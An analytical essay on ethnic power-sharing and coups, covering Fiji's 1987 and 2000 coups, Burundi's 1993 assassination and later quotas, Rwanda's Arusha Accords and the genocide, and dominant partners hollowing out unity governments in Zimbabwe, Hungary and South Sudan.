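In the mid-1980s, Fiji's new Labour Party appealed to voters by class instead of ethnicity. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian doctor. Labour's coalition with the National Federation Party won 28 seats to the Alliance's 24 in April 1987 (EBSCO, *Fiji's Elected Government Is Ousted by the Military*). At least six of the coalition's members must have held seats reserved for indigenous Fijians or general voters. But the coalition won only about 9 percent of the indigenous vote in the seats where indigenous Fijians voted separately.

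Bavadra's cabinet had seven ministers from each of the two communities. The constitution would have made it hard for them to take indigenous land, because changing the main laws on indigenous interests required the consent of some of the senators nominated by the Great Council of Chiefs, which represented the indigenous aristocracy. Even so, a meeting of 2,000 indigenous Fijians demanded a new constitution under which their people would "always control the government". On 14 May Lieutenant-Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led a military takeover.

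The governor-general then brokered a compromise, the Deuba Accord. The two main parties would share an interim government equally while a committee under a foreign expert prepared a new constitution. Rabuka staged a second coup on 25 September, the day set for announcing the accord, and later declared Fiji a republic. Equal shares might have protected indigenous Fijians during the talks, but the accord could not guarantee them a majority afterwards.

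Fiji's 1990 constitution reserved 37 of the 70 seats in the House for indigenous Fijians and 27 for Indo-Fijians, and required the prime minister to be an indigenous Fijian. Albert Blaustein, an American lawyer who helped draft it, advised that the rule about the prime minister was superfluous because indigenous Fijians would control the House anyway, but the government kept it.

### The 1997 reform and the coup of 2000

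With a guaranteed majority, indigenous politicians had less reason to stay united. The Alliance broke up, and rival indigenous parties needed Indo-Fijian votes in parliament to form a government. Rabuka himself became prime minister in 1992 with Labour's support, which he got by promising constitutional reform. Private investment had also fallen sharply since the coups, and the World Bank, Britain, Australia and New Zealand were pressing for change.

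Emigration made reform less frightening to indigenous Fijians. *1987 Coup* reports that more than 12,000 Indo-Fijians and other minorities left within two years of the coups. The number of Indo-Fijians grew by 19 percent between 1976 and 1986, then fell by 3.5 percent over the next decade. Cottrell and Ghai attribute the decline in their share of the population to emigration and a lower birth rate.

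Rabuka and the National Federation Party's leader, Jai Ram Reddy, negotiated a new constitution in 1997. It kept most of the ethnic seats but dropped the guarantee of indigenous control. Every member of parliament present voted for it, though Rabuka had apparently told his ministers they would lose their posts if they didn't. Many indigenous members regretted giving up their dominance.

In the 1999 election, voters decisively rejected both leaders' parties, and Labour's Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A year later, a group of indigenous Fijians led by the businessman George Speight took Chaudhry's government hostage in parliament. The army then took over and abrogated the constitution. It seized power again in 2006 and ruled for eight years, according to The Diplomat (2020).

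### Was it the census or the ballot?

Indigenous Fijians' share of the population had been rising for at least 20 years by 1987, and together with the general voters, their usual allies, they were already a slight majority. The census figures therefore don't support the idea that they acted because they were falling behind in numbers. If they feared only being outnumbered, they had good reason to wait. In 2000 they were a majority on their own, and a coup still took place.

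Indo-Fijians were the group in demographic decline. They had a chance to loosen the quotas in 1975, when a royal commission recommended a partial move away from ethnic representation, but both the National Federation Party and the Alliance let the proposal drop. By one account, the Federation Party's leaders calculated that equal seats would favour Indo-Fijians as their numbers fell. Emigration sped up the shift towards an indigenous majority but did not start it.

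The Alliance and its supporters feared losing votes. Control of the government could change hands while Parliament's ethnic shares stayed the same, because a few indigenous voters and some multi-ethnic seats were enough to give the other side a majority. Bavadra had been in office for only a month, hardly long enough to change who served in the army, which the losing side could use to reverse the result.

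Indigenous voters may still have felt outnumbered. Cottrell and Ghai describe a "minority complex" that persisted after indigenous Fijians became the majority. But this feeling existed throughout the 1970s and 1980s, so it cannot explain why the first coup came just after the Alliance lost power.

### Burundi's elected president and its army

In Burundi the population balance was far more lopsided and hardly changed. Huslid and Aké (1995), in *Report of the Preparatory Fact-Finding Mission to Burundi to the Secretary-General*, put the Hutu at about 85 percent of the population and the Tutsi at 14 percent, but Tutsis had held political, military and economic power since independence in 1962. Belgium, the former colonial power, had given them the most important administrative posts, and they had better access to higher education.

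From 1988 the military ruler, Pierre Buyoya, carried out political reforms that led to free elections in June 1993. Melchior Ndadaye, a Hutu, defeated him. Buyoya conceded and handed over power on 9 July, according to Tufts University. Ndadaye chose a Tutsi, Sylvie Kinigi, as prime minister and an army officer as defence minister.

On 21 October 1993, a group of Tutsi officers assassinated Burundi's president, Melchior Ndadaye, and several other leaders of his party were killed. USIP's *Commission of Inquiry* describes how Hutu peasants then massacred Tutsis and the army killed thousands of Hutus. The Mail & Guardian reports an estimate of 50,000 dead in the following weeks.

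In Burundi in 1993, Ndadaye shared offices by choice, not under a settlement like Fiji's, and the Tutsis' main protection against the Hutu majority was the army. Elections had given that majority political power for the first time in decades. If people voted along ethnic lines, a Tutsi officer could not expect his group to win the next election either.

The delay suggests that the officers also feared losing control of the army. If they had objected only to losing the election, they could have struck in June, before Ndadaye took office. By October they faced a president who might in time appoint new commanders and recruit more Hutu soldiers. But a plot also takes time to organise, so the timing is weak evidence of what the officers feared.

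The coup failed at first because the plotters could not establish a government, but its longer-term effects were more favourable to opponents of Hutu rule. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1996* (1996) describes how, by 1995, Tutsi-dominated factions had used violence, intimidation and political obstruction to regain the control they had lost at the polls. A largely Hutu rebel movement was fighting the army, and in July 1996 Buyoya seized power again.

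### Ethnic armies and coups

Harkness (2016) notes in *The ethnic army and the state* that early cross-national studies found little consistent evidence linking ethnicity to coups. Harkness examines a more specific cause, changes to which ethnic groups may serve and rise in the army. When a ruler creates an ethnic army by filling it with members of his own group, officers from other groups expect to lose their careers and have a reason to strike while they still command troops.

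To test this, Harkness collected data on the history of African armies and on rulers' attempts to change their ethnic makeup, drawing on published work and archives in Africa, Europe and the United States. Harkness (2018), *Statistical Tests*, mainly compares countries whose rulers built ethnic armies after independence, when the officer corps was still diverse, with other African countries. The first group had nearly four times as many coup attempts.

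Harkness also finds that dismantling an ethnic army during a later move to democracy destabilised governments. In these cases, the favoured group's officers stand to lose. Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel* gives the example of Kenya, where President Daniel arap Moi began dismantling the ethnically stacked army he had inherited from Jomo Kenyatta. After he purged the high command, junior Luo and Kikuyu officers seized the airport and the radio station in Nairobi. Loyal units put down the revolt.

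Burundi resembles this second pattern, although Ndadaye died before he could change the army much. Fiji, which is outside Harkness's African data, fits less well because indigenous soldiers struck without any sign that Bavadra was about to replace them.

The fourfold difference may overstate the effect of ethnic recruitment. Rulers who already fear a coup are probably more likely to fill the army with their own ethnic group, so some of these countries might have had more coup attempts anyway. Still, officers who expect a purge have a motive to act and, unlike most voters who expect to lose an election, also have the means.

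### The ruler can strike first too

*The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) examines why a ruler might strike first. Leaders who take power together in sub-Saharan Africa often share control of the army. None can be sure that the others won't use their troops to take over, so each builds a personal following in the security forces. The others see this as a threat, and the ruler may purge his partners before they can remove him.

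Roessler combined a dataset on which ethnic groups hold power with new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. He found that excluding a group lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the first three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime.

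The comparison exaggerates the effect of exclusion if rulers purge the partners who were already most likely to fight. Groups in government also have a low rate of rebellion to begin with, because they can attempt a coup and have less need to rebel. But other figures show a similar pattern. *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) calculates from Roessler's later data that groups in government were 2.2 times more likely than excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. Authoritarian regimes that excluded at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 percent of years, compared with 15 percent for more inclusive ones.

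*The Dictator’s Powersharing Dilemma* argues that a ruler may refuse to share power with a group strong enough to rebel, contrary to the usual conclusion. A large group that could win a civil war may also be good at staging coups. The ruler then shares power only if the group's strength improves its chances in a rebellion much more than in a coup. In Angola after independence, the ruler excluded a strong rival even though a rebellion was likely.

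The same analysis explains why rulers sometimes share power with a small group. If colonial rulers had favoured a minority in the army, a purge of that minority might provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Similarly, Ndadaye could leave Tutsi officers in command and risk a coup, or remove them and risk one sooner. Even guaranteed Tutsi seats in parliament would not have settled who commanded the troops. Burundi's later quotas addressed this by covering the army as well.

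### Ethnic fear or private interest?

Many coup leaders had personal interests to protect. Refworld's *Burundi* reports that the country's three presidents between 1965 and 1993 came from the same Tutsi lineages in Bururi province and chose their closest aides from their extended families. These families had far more to lose from Ndadaye's presidency than most Tutsis did. The coup did little to protect ordinary Tutsis, thousands of whom lived among Hutu neighbours with no soldiers nearby.

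At the United Nations' *Security Council 3571st meeting* (1995), one speaker blamed Burundi's coup on "a handful of military officers" and said the high command had tried to restore the government. But Hutus accused the Tutsi-dominated establishment of stalling the country's own inquiry, and the Mail & Guardian reported that key witnesses had disappeared or died. The speech is therefore not enough to clear the rest of the army.

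In Fiji, the 1987 election result threatened chiefs and politicians who had benefited from Alliance rule. Sherlock's *Constitutional and Political Change in Fiji* describes young Fijians questioning the chiefs' authority and others working with Indo-Fijians in trade unions. Labour gave both groups a party to vote for. The 1990 constitution strengthened the Great Council of Chiefs and gave urban Fijians, a third of the indigenous population, only 13.5 percent of the indigenous seats. Protecting indigenous Fijians from Indo-Fijians would not have required taking seats from those in towns, which suggests that the 1987 coup had other aims too.

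But private interests don't explain why so many others supported the coup. At a constitutional committee's hearings in 1987, most of the indigenous individuals and groups who spoke wanted guaranteed dominance and disagreed mainly about how small a role to leave for Indo-Fijians. Chiefs and officers could use an existing fear of losing power, and some of them encouraged it.

Personal and group motives are hard to separate when a career depends on ethnicity. A Tutsi officer promoted through relatives in Bururi could lose his command because his group lost power, even if he cared little about other Tutsis. Roessler found that an ethnic group becomes more likely to rebel after one of its leaders is purged, which suggests how such a private quarrel can spread. Offering the group seats or civil rights may then not satisfy the officers, who can still block the deal by force.

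## Did the 1993 Arusha Accords help to cause the Rwandan genocide?

Hutus were the large majority in Burundi and in neighbouring Rwanda, but in Rwanda they also controlled the government and the army. On 4 August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana agreed to share both with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel army of mostly Tutsi exiles. Eight months later Hutu extremists began a genocide against Rwanda's Tutsis and also killed Hutus who supported the settlement. In *The Arusha Accords and the Failure of International Intervention in Rwanda*, Stettenheim puts the death toll at between 800,000 and one million, though some estimates are lower.

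The people who organised and carried out the killing are responsible for it. Scholars disagree about whether the terms of the settlement made the extremists more likely to attack.

### What the accords gave each side

Anti-Tutsi violence from 1959 onwards drove many Tutsis abroad, and by 1990 the refugees and their descendants numbered almost 600,000. The Front invaded from Uganda that October. Habyarimana had ruled since 1973 with a circle of northern Hutus, but war, an economic slump and pressure from donors pushed him to bring opposition parties into his government in April 1992. Foreign Minister Boniface Ngulinzira, an opposition politician, then led the government's team at the talks in Arusha, Tanzania, and repeatedly agreed to terms that Habyarimana rejected.

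The shares below come from the copy of the *Protocol of Agreement on Power-Sharing* (1993) in the PA-X database of peace agreements and from a scan of the original.

| Party | Cabinet posts | Assembly seats |
|---|---|---|
| MRND (Habyarimana's party) | 5 | 11 |
| Rwandan Patriotic Front | 5 | 11 |
| MDR (opposition) | 4, including prime minister | 11 |
| PSD (opposition) | 3 | 11 |
| PL (opposition) | 3 | 11 |
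| PDC (opposition) | 1 | 4 |
| Each other registered party | 0 | 1 |

The MRND kept the presidency and the defence ministry, while the Front got the interior ministry. But under the *Protocol of Agreement on Power-Sharing*, the president had no veto, and the cabinet would decide even what he said in his messages to the nation. If ministers could not agree, two-thirds of those present could settle most questions. The Front and the opposition had 16 of the 21 posts, two more than they needed for a two-thirds majority of the full cabinet. Decisions on defence and security required consensus, so the MRND could block them.

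The new government also had to replace or confirm every local official within three months. This threatened the hold on the countryside that the MRND had built up while it was the only legal party.

The protocol did not mention the CDR, an extremist Hutu party, by name. It gave cabinet posts only to the Front and the parties already in government, which could admit others only by consensus. The CDR could have had one of the 70 Assembly seats if it accepted the accords and signed a code rejecting violence and ethnic discrimination.

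Under the *Protocol of Agreement on the Integration of the Armed Forces*, the government would supply 60 percent of a 13,000-strong army and the Front 40 percent. The two sides would split command posts equally from headquarters down to battalion, and each unit's commander and deputy had to come from different sides. The equal split did not cover junior officers.

The government side would therefore have had 7,800 places in the army. In late 1992 it had some 30,000 men, according to Human Rights Watch's *Choosing War*. Even if its men had also filled all 6,000 places in the new gendarmerie, more than half of them would have had to leave.

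### The offensive of February 1993

The two sides agreed on how to divide the cabinet in January 1993, before they settled how to divide the army. The MRND and the CDR organised street protests, and attackers killed more than 300 Tutsis in the north-west. On 8 February the Front launched an offensive, which it presented as a response to the massacre. The National Security Archive lists the offensive as a ceasefire violation. The offensive doubled the territory the Front controlled and showed that the government's army was weaker than the Front's.

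In the army talks, the government first proposed giving the Front about 20 percent of the troops, to match what it took to be the Tutsi share of the population. The Front wanted half. The Tanzanian mediator, Ami Mpungwe, disliked ethnic shares and refused to pass on the government's proposal. The Front ended up with 40 percent of the troops and half the senior commands.

The Tutsi share of the population had not doubled, so the new terms reflected military strength much more than population size. The offensive doesn't fully explain the difference, because Mpungwe opposed the government's formula anyway and the government's negotiating team was badly divided. An American official, Charles Snyder, had advised the Front to seek a smaller share of the army than it could win. Stettenheim reports that observers thought the Front would have accepted less on some key points.

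The offensive also made the opposition parties, whose votes the Front needed in the new government, more suspicious that the Front did not really want to share power.

### From the signing to 6 April 1994

The opposition parties had begun to split before the signing. In July 1993 an MDR meeting expelled Faustin Twagiramungu, whom the accords would name as prime minister. Factions of the MDR and other parties moved towards the MRND and the CDR and called themselves "Power", short for Hutu Power. Personal rivalries, which Habyarimana encouraged, contributed to the splits. *Structural violence and the struggle for state power in Rwanda* argues that the Arusha process itself raised tensions among the elite, because in Rwanda the winner tended to take all the power.

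These splits threatened the majority that the accords had created. The Front and the four opposition parties had 48 of the 70 Assembly seats, and the Assembly needed 47 members present to meet. If two deputies defected to the MRND's side, that side could block meetings by staying away. If three ministers defected, the MRND's opponents would lose their two-thirds majority in the cabinet. Each party chose its own deputies, so the two wings of a divided party fought over who would fill its seats.

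A new radio station, Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, went on air that July and broadcast attacks on the accords and on Tutsis. After Tutsi officers murdered Burundi's President Ndadaye in October, about 300,000 Hutu refugees fled to Rwanda, where extremists cited his death as a warning of what Tutsi soldiers would do. Many Hutus who might have supported the accords now listened to the extremists. Mpungwe believes that the murder also turned Habyarimana decisively against the settlement. In December 600 of the Front's soldiers moved into the capital, Kigali, as the accords allowed, and the extremists presented this as the start of a Tutsi takeover.

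The new institutions were due within 37 days of the signing, according to PA-X's *Arusha Agreement*. They had to wait for a UN force, UNAMIR, which began to arrive only in November. An attempt to install the government on 8 January 1994 failed because of deadlocks within the MDR and the PL. Another failed in February. That month, assassins killed the PSD's leader, Félicien Gatabazi, and others killed the CDR's Martin Bucyana in reprisal. Meanwhile, the hardliners kept control of the army and local administration. By early April they had about 2,000 militiamen in Kigali, Human Rights Watch reports, and the army had some 7,000 soldiers in and around the city.

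On 6 April missiles brought down Habyarimana's plane as he returned from a summit where regional leaders had pressed him to carry out the accords. Who fired them is still disputed. Militiamen were soon killing people at roadblocks across Kigali. On 7 April soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian peacekeepers. Ngulinzira, who had negotiated much of the settlement, was killed within days. The Front resumed fighting on 8 April and declared the war over on 18 July.

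### Did the hardliners have too little to lose?

A review of Bruce Jones's *Peacemaking in Rwanda* (2002) notes that by almost all indicators the war should have ended in a successful settlement. Under the accords, both sides had seats in government, a set share of the army and a UN promise of security.

Critics reply that the accords took too much from the people best able to wreck them. Ian Linden, one of the writers Stettenheim cites, called the accords "too much, too far, too fast". The president would have become largely a figurehead. MRND officials would have lost control of many districts, and many officers and soldiers would have lost their posts. Leaders also risked prosecution, since the Supreme Court could try the president. In 1992 Habyarimana had apparently offered in private to resign in return for an amnesty.

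By the test that Meng and colleagues propose for power-sharing, the hardliners had little reason to keep this deal, because they would lose most of what they had if they kept it. They also had a declining party's usual motive for quick, preventive action. Joint training of the new army would take about seven months, and after that they could no longer count on its units to obey them.

Habyarimana's supporters did not all face the same losses, however. Elections were due after 22 months, according to Cultural Survival, and the MRND could hope to do well because most voters were Hutu. The Tanzanian mediators assured Habyarimana that he would have a fair chance, and Stettenheim thinks he partly believed them. An officer who was about to lose his command had less reason to wait for elections. Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who ran the defence ministry's administration, threatened during the talks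 to bring about "an apocalypse".

The argument explains an attack on the settlement much better than it explains genocide. A coup or the murder of a few dozen politicians could have stopped the accords. Massacring civilians across the country did nothing to stop the Front's army, and the regime lost the war in about 100 days. The hardliners may have risked a war because they expected France to rescue them, as it had helped Habyarimana in 1990, but that would not explain why they tried to exterminate the Tutsis.

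### War, planning and the Front's strategy

The political scientist Scott Straus puts more weight on what happened after 6 April. For *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. Many told him they had joined in because they feared the Front after the president's death or because other Hutus pressured them. Straus argues that the hardliners turned to genocide as the war resumed, rather than carrying out a detailed plan made long before.

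Prisoners have a reason to blame fear and pressure. Their answers are also better evidence of why ordinary people took part than of why leaders told them to. And the killing in Kigali started before the Front resumed fighting, so the leaders were not simply reacting to its advance. But the fear was real, and Human Rights Watch says the repeated delays in carrying out the accords contributed to it. The eight-month delay may have done as much harm as the terms of the accords, because it left two hostile forces in the capital with no new government over them.

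Human Rights Watch found substantial evidence of earlier preparation. In October 1992 the defence ministry received 20,000 rifles and 20,000 hand grenades, although the army was not expanding. Officials sent local police forces more guns than they had men to use them, and one commune had 34 rifles for 18 policemen. After the army's chief of staff was in an accident, a list of 331 supposed supporters of the Front was found in his car. Bagosora's 1993 diary contained a plan to arm and train civilians in their home districts.

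Some of these steps closely followed progress in the talks. The government asked local officials what weapons and equipment their police needed less than two weeks after the first protocol. A secret group of soldiers threatened "traitors" in an open letter just after the deal on cabinet seats. But in December 1990, 19 months before the Arusha talks opened, a group of university staff had already proposed training all adult men to fight. So the accords can't have been the original reason for arming civilians, though they may have made it seem more urgent.

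It is also unclear when preparing for war turned into preparing for genocide. In 2008 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Bagosora of genocide but acquitted him of conspiracy to commit it, finding that the prosecution had not proved a conspiracy before 7 April 1994. The weapons and lists made it possible to kill faster and on a larger scale, whatever their original purpose.

A third group of critics faults the Front's strategy. The Front went on the offensive while massacres were already taking place, demanded a large share of the army and resisted a bigger role for the UN force. Herman Cohen, who directed American policy on Africa during the early talks, later suggested that Washington should have condemned the 1990 invasion and pressed for internal reform first. This might have lowered the risk of genocide, but it would have left the refugees waiting on a government that had long refused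 to let them return, and Tutsis inside Rwanda dependent on an army that had done little to protect them. The Front's choices made the hardliners more afraid of losing power, but the hardliners were responsible for the decision to kill civilians.

### Would including the extremists have helped?

A dispute over whether to let the CDR into the government delayed the power-sharing talks for several weeks. Mpungwe and foreign observers pressed the Front to accept the party. One Western diplomat argued that it would be less dangerous "inside the tent" than outside trying to burn it down. The Front replied that the extremists would destroy any shared government they joined, and that a new government and a merged army could soon control them. The Front prevailed and the CDR was kept out, but neither the new government nor the merged army was ever formed.

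Stedman (2000), in *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War*, defines "spoilers" as leaders who see a peace as a threat to their power, world view and interests and use violence to undermine it. Jones, in *Peacemaking in Rwanda*, lists the lack of a coherent strategy for managing spoilers as one of several reasons the peace failed. Such a strategy could have meant offering the extremists enough to accept the peace, or disarming them. The mediators did not offer enough, and UNAMIR had neither the orders nor the equipment to disarm them.

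A ministry would have given the CDR's leaders something to lose. It would also have given them a veto over defence decisions, which needed consensus, but MRND ministers already had that veto. The accords also allowed the government to ask the Supreme Court to expel a party that broke the code, though it is unclear whether the army would have obeyed such a ruling.

The MRND's record is the best reason to doubt that a ministry would have been enough. The party had five, including defence, and many of its leaders were still among the main organisers of the genocide. Stettenheim notes that the extremists argued hard for the CDR's inclusion at first but seem to have lost interest in the process during the army talks, which suggests they cared more about their commands than about cabinet posts. A bigger share of the army might have kept them in the settlement, but the Front's soldiers would then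 have had to disarm and to trust officers whose allies were already organising massacres of Tutsis.

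## How does a dominant partner empty a unity government of power?

The government that the Arusha Accords promised Rwanda never took office. In Zimbabwe, South Sudan and Burundi, former enemies governed together for years, but one side ended up with nearly all the power. This hollowing out can be hard to prove while it is happening, because the junior partner's ministers keep their titles and salaries.

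The dominant partner usually starts by keeping the ministries that control soldiers and police. It then delays reforms that would weaken its hold on them, encourages splits in the junior partner, and spends public money on its own supporters. Finally, it wins or postpones the next election. Few dominant partners have needed all of these steps.

Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, treats a peace agreement as a pact that gives certain leaders access to the state's resources, which they spend on their armed forces and on rewards for their followers. He studied agreements signed in Africa and Asia between 1989 and 2006, and found fewer deaths in fighting with groups outside the deal where leaders had shared posts in the national government. He theorizes that the signatories defend their pact together against outsiders. But a signatory that controls most of the revenue and troops can also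 use them against its partner.

### Zimbabwe, 2009 to 2013

Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, had governed Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. In March 2008 it narrowly lost its majority in parliament, and Morgan Tsvangirai of the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC) led the first round of the presidential election by 47.9 percent to Mugabe's 43.2. Soldiers and militias then attacked MDC supporters, and Tsvangirai withdrew before the runoff. That September, neighbouring states pressed the parties into a power-sharing deal, the Global Political Agreement. Mugabe remained president, and Tsvangirai became prime minister in February 2009.

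The MDC had already split in 2005, and each wing received its own share of the 31 ministries.

| Party | Ministers | Ministries included |
|---|---|---|
| ZANU-PF | 15 | Defence, justice, mines, lands, information |
| MDC (Tsvangirai) | 13 | Finance, health, energy |
| MDC (smaller wing) | 3 | Education, industry |

The two MDC parties had a majority of one in the cabinet, but Mugabe chaired it and it was supposed to decide by consensus. The intelligence service also answered to his office. ZANU-PF and Tsvangirai's party each supplied a minister for home affairs, the ministry in charge of the police, but Mugabe's police commissioner kept his job. On the day ministers took office, police arrested Roy Bennett, the MDC's choice for deputy agriculture minister. A court acquitted him in 2010, but Mugabe still refused to swear him in.

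The finance ministry was the MDC's most important post, but it could spend only the money it received. The army had taken over the Marange diamond fields in 2008, and ZANU-PF ran the mines ministry. Finance minister Tendai Biti budgeted for about $600 million in diamond revenue in 2012 but reported receiving roughly $40 million. The forecast may have been too high, and nobody has established how much of the shortfall, if any, went to ZANU-PF's campaign.

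In the agreement, the parties also promised to reform the media, the security forces and the way elections were run. Voters approved a new constitution in March 2013, but most of the other reforms were incomplete when the Constitutional Court ordered an election by 31 July. Mugabe won the presidency with 61 percent of the vote to Tsvangirai's 34. ZANU-PF took 160 of the 210 constituencies, up from 99 in 2008, and governed alone.

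Fraud may not account for all of this. The Zimbabwe Election Support Network, a group of local observers, said that up to a million voters, mostly in towns, had been unable to vote. Mugabe won by about 940,000 votes, so on that estimate the missing voters could have changed the result only if nearly all of them had backed Tsvangirai. Surveys for Freedom House, an American democracy group, also found that support for Tsvangirai's party had fallen from 38 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2012, while ZANU-PF's had risen from 17 to 31 percent. But almost half the people interviewed in 2012 would not say how they would vote, and some of them were probably afraid to.

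ZANU-PF always had more armed force than the MDC, but it regained electoral support during the partnership. In 2008 hyperinflation made soldiers' and teachers' pay nearly worthless. The unity government switched to foreign currency and prices stabilised, with an MDC finance minister doing much of the work. The MDC had joined the government to rescue the economy, and in doing so it helped ZANU-PF survive. If the MDC had stayed out, Mugabe might have fallen, or he might have kept power by force over a poorer country.

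### Hungary, 1945 to 1949

In Hungary's November 1945 election, the Smallholders' Party won 57 percent of the vote and 245 of the 409 seats in parliament, while the Communists won 17 percent and 70 seats. But the Soviet army occupied the country, and the Soviet authorities insisted on a coalition. The Communists got the interior ministry, which controlled the police.

Hungary's Communists removed their rivals a few at a time, which their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, called "salami tactics". In March 1946 the Communists and their allies made the Smallholders expel about 20 of their own deputies. The police then claimed to have uncovered a conspiracy, and in February 1947 Soviet troops arrested the Smallholders' general secretary, Béla Kovács. Prime Minister Ferenc Nagy resigned that spring while in Switzerland, after threats against him and with his young son still in Hungary.

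Hungary's Communists came first in the August 1947 election with 22 percent, helped by organised multiple voting. They absorbed the Social Democrats in 1948, and in May 1949 voters could choose only a single government list. The underlying balance of strength had hardly shifted, because the Soviet army had been there from the start. The Communists used their control of the police to turn Soviet backing into control of parliament without an open coup.

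### South Sudan under the 2018 agreement

South Sudan became independent in 2011, and two years later its president, Salva Kiir, and his former deputy, Riek Machar, went to war. Their 2018 peace agreement gave Kiir's side 20 of 35 ministries and 332 of 550 seats in parliament. Machar's party, the SPLM-IO, got nine ministries and 128 seats, and Machar became first vice president when the unity government took office in 2020.

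Machar's party held the defence ministry until March 2023, when Kiir dismissed the minister, Angelina Teny, who is Machar's wife. Kiir took the ministry for his own party and gave Machar's party the interior ministry in exchange. The rival armies were supposed to merge before the unity government was formed, but the first joint units did not graduate until August 2022, and few of them went into service. As in Powell's model of weak institutions, the stronger side could undermine the deal before its main safeguard, the merged army, existed.

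The SPLM-IO was also splitting. Its military chief, Simon Gatwech Dual, broke with Machar in 2021 and later made his own deal with Kiir. A dominant partner does not always have to cause such splits. Hartzell and Mehler point out that a rebel movement's politicians often gain from a settlement while its commanders lose influence. In a chapter of their book, John Ishiyama studies 53 armed groups that became political parties and finds that territorial power-sharing in particular made them more likely to split. In another chapter, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham finds that territorial concessions divide opposition movements at first but leave them less divided in the long run.

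In March 2025 the White Army, a militia drawn mostly from Machar's Nuer ethnic group, attacked an army base at Nasir. The government accused Machar of orchestrating it and put him under house arrest. According to allAfrica's *South Sudan*, an analysis from September 2026, Kiir then reshuffled the cabinet without the consultation the agreement required, and replaced Machar's ministers with members of a friendly SPLM-IO faction under Stephen Par Kuol, the peacebuilding minister. This kept the SPLM-IO's name in the government while removing the people who had fought Kiir.

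Prosecutors charged Machar with treason, murder and crimes against humanity, and his trial began in September 2025. At the 125th hearing, on 28 October 2026, he rejected the accusations and called the case political, according to allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan* (2026). If he did order the attack, the junior partner broke the agreement first. That would not justify Kiir's other actions, because prosecuting eight defendants did not require him to choose new leaders for their party.

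Kiir next changed the election rules. Amendments in July 2026 dropped the requirements for a census and a permanent constitution before the vote. In September he dismissed the head of the election commission, then dissolved parliament and the unity government. Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) reports that a law he had signed the same day removed all the vice presidents appointed under the 2018 deal but let the president stay until the winner took office. The decree left the security institutions as they were.

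The road map to elections had always included dissolving the transitional government, so Kiir could present the move as carrying out the agreement. Policy analyst Abraham Awolich, quoted in ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026), said that dissolving it "in one stroke without a new political settlement" violated the deal. His objection seems right, because the parties had agreed to dissolve a shared government, and by September 2026 Kiir had already taken most of Machar's share.

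On 14 November the commission moved the election from 22 December 2026 to 11 February 2027. Its chairman later said that the remaining legal steps could not be completed in the 40 days left. By late November the commission had reportedly received only $30 million of its $276 million budget, according to AFP's *Historic South Sudan voter registration prompts pride and scepticism*. Money and logistics may therefore partly explain the delay. But Machar cannot run, so Kiir has little to fear from the vote whenever it happens.

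Kiir was already the stronger partner in 2018, and the gap widened while they governed together. Machar had to live in the capital, surrounded by Kiir's forces, while his own unpaid army broke up in the provinces. Wars in Sudan and Congo also helped Kiir by drawing foreign attention away from the agreement, and Uganda sent troops to support him shortly before Machar's arrest.

Kiir has stripped the unity government of power without defeating the opposition. Machar's wing still holds territory, and its acting chairman has threatened to treat anyone who registers voters there as a "prisoner of war", according to the Associated Press' *South Sudan says it will hold first-ever election in December* (2026). Weakening the unity government ended the contest for some years in Zimbabwe, where the MDC had no army to return to, but it has brought back the war in South Sudan.

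### Burundi's quotas after 2000

Burundi's civil war began after Tutsi officers killed President Ndadaye in 1993. The peace agreement signed in Arusha in 2000 set ethnic quotas that later went into the constitution.

| Institution | Hutu | Tutsi |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 60% at most | 40% at most |
| National Assembly | 60% | 40% |
| Senate | 50% | 50% |
| Army and police | 50% at most | 50% at most |

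The small Twa community received three seats in each chamber, outside these percentages. Women were to hold at least 30 percent of posts in parliament and the cabinet. The system also covers municipal administrations (Ndayiragije, Meier and Vandeginste, 2024, *Burundi’s quota for women in politics has had mixed results*).

The CNDD-FDD, a largely Hutu rebel movement, had stayed out of the 2000 agreement. It joined the transitional government in late 2003 with four ministries, then won the 2005 election with almost 59 percent of the vote, and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president. The population had not changed much since 1993, but a Hutu party could now win an election without being overthrown by the army, because the settlement had brought thousands of former rebels into the army.

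The quotas limited how many Hutus could hold office but not how many posts one party could hold. The CNDD-FDD recruited Tutsis and put them on its lists, so it could fill the Tutsi seats with its own members. A party could therefore win every seat and still meet the ethnic quotas.

The party then removed other limits on its power. In 2015 Nkurunziza sought a third term, though the 2000 agreement allowed a president only two. He argued that his first term didn't count because parliament had elected him, and the constitutional court agreed. Wiener Zeitung's *Ein Brodeln unter der Oberfläche* reports that the court's vice-president fled abroad and said the judges had not been free to decide. Nkurunziza's government survived a coup attempt, and he won the election after an opposition boycott.

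In a 2018 referendum, 73 percent of voters approved a new constitution with seven-year presidential terms, as TRT World's *Burundi approves new constitution extending presidential term limit* reports. Rights groups described a climate of fear during the campaign. A less noticed change did more damage to the settlement by letting a simple majority pass ordinary laws, which had needed two-thirds. Tutsi deputies kept their quota of 40 percent of the seats but could no longer block a bill by voting together. The new constitution also ended the guarantee of cabinet seats for smaller parties that won more than 5 percent of the vote.

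The 2018 constitution also gave the Senate five years to decide whether to end or extend the quotas. DW's *Warundi wapinga mfumo wa kuendesha nchi kikabila* (2023) reports that many participants at the Senate's review meeting in the summer of 2023 wanted to abolish them, while opposition politicians objected. The review's conclusions were due to go to the government, but it is unclear what the government did with them. The quotas were still in the constitution in 2025, when the CNDD-FDD won all 100 directly elected seats in the National Assembly.

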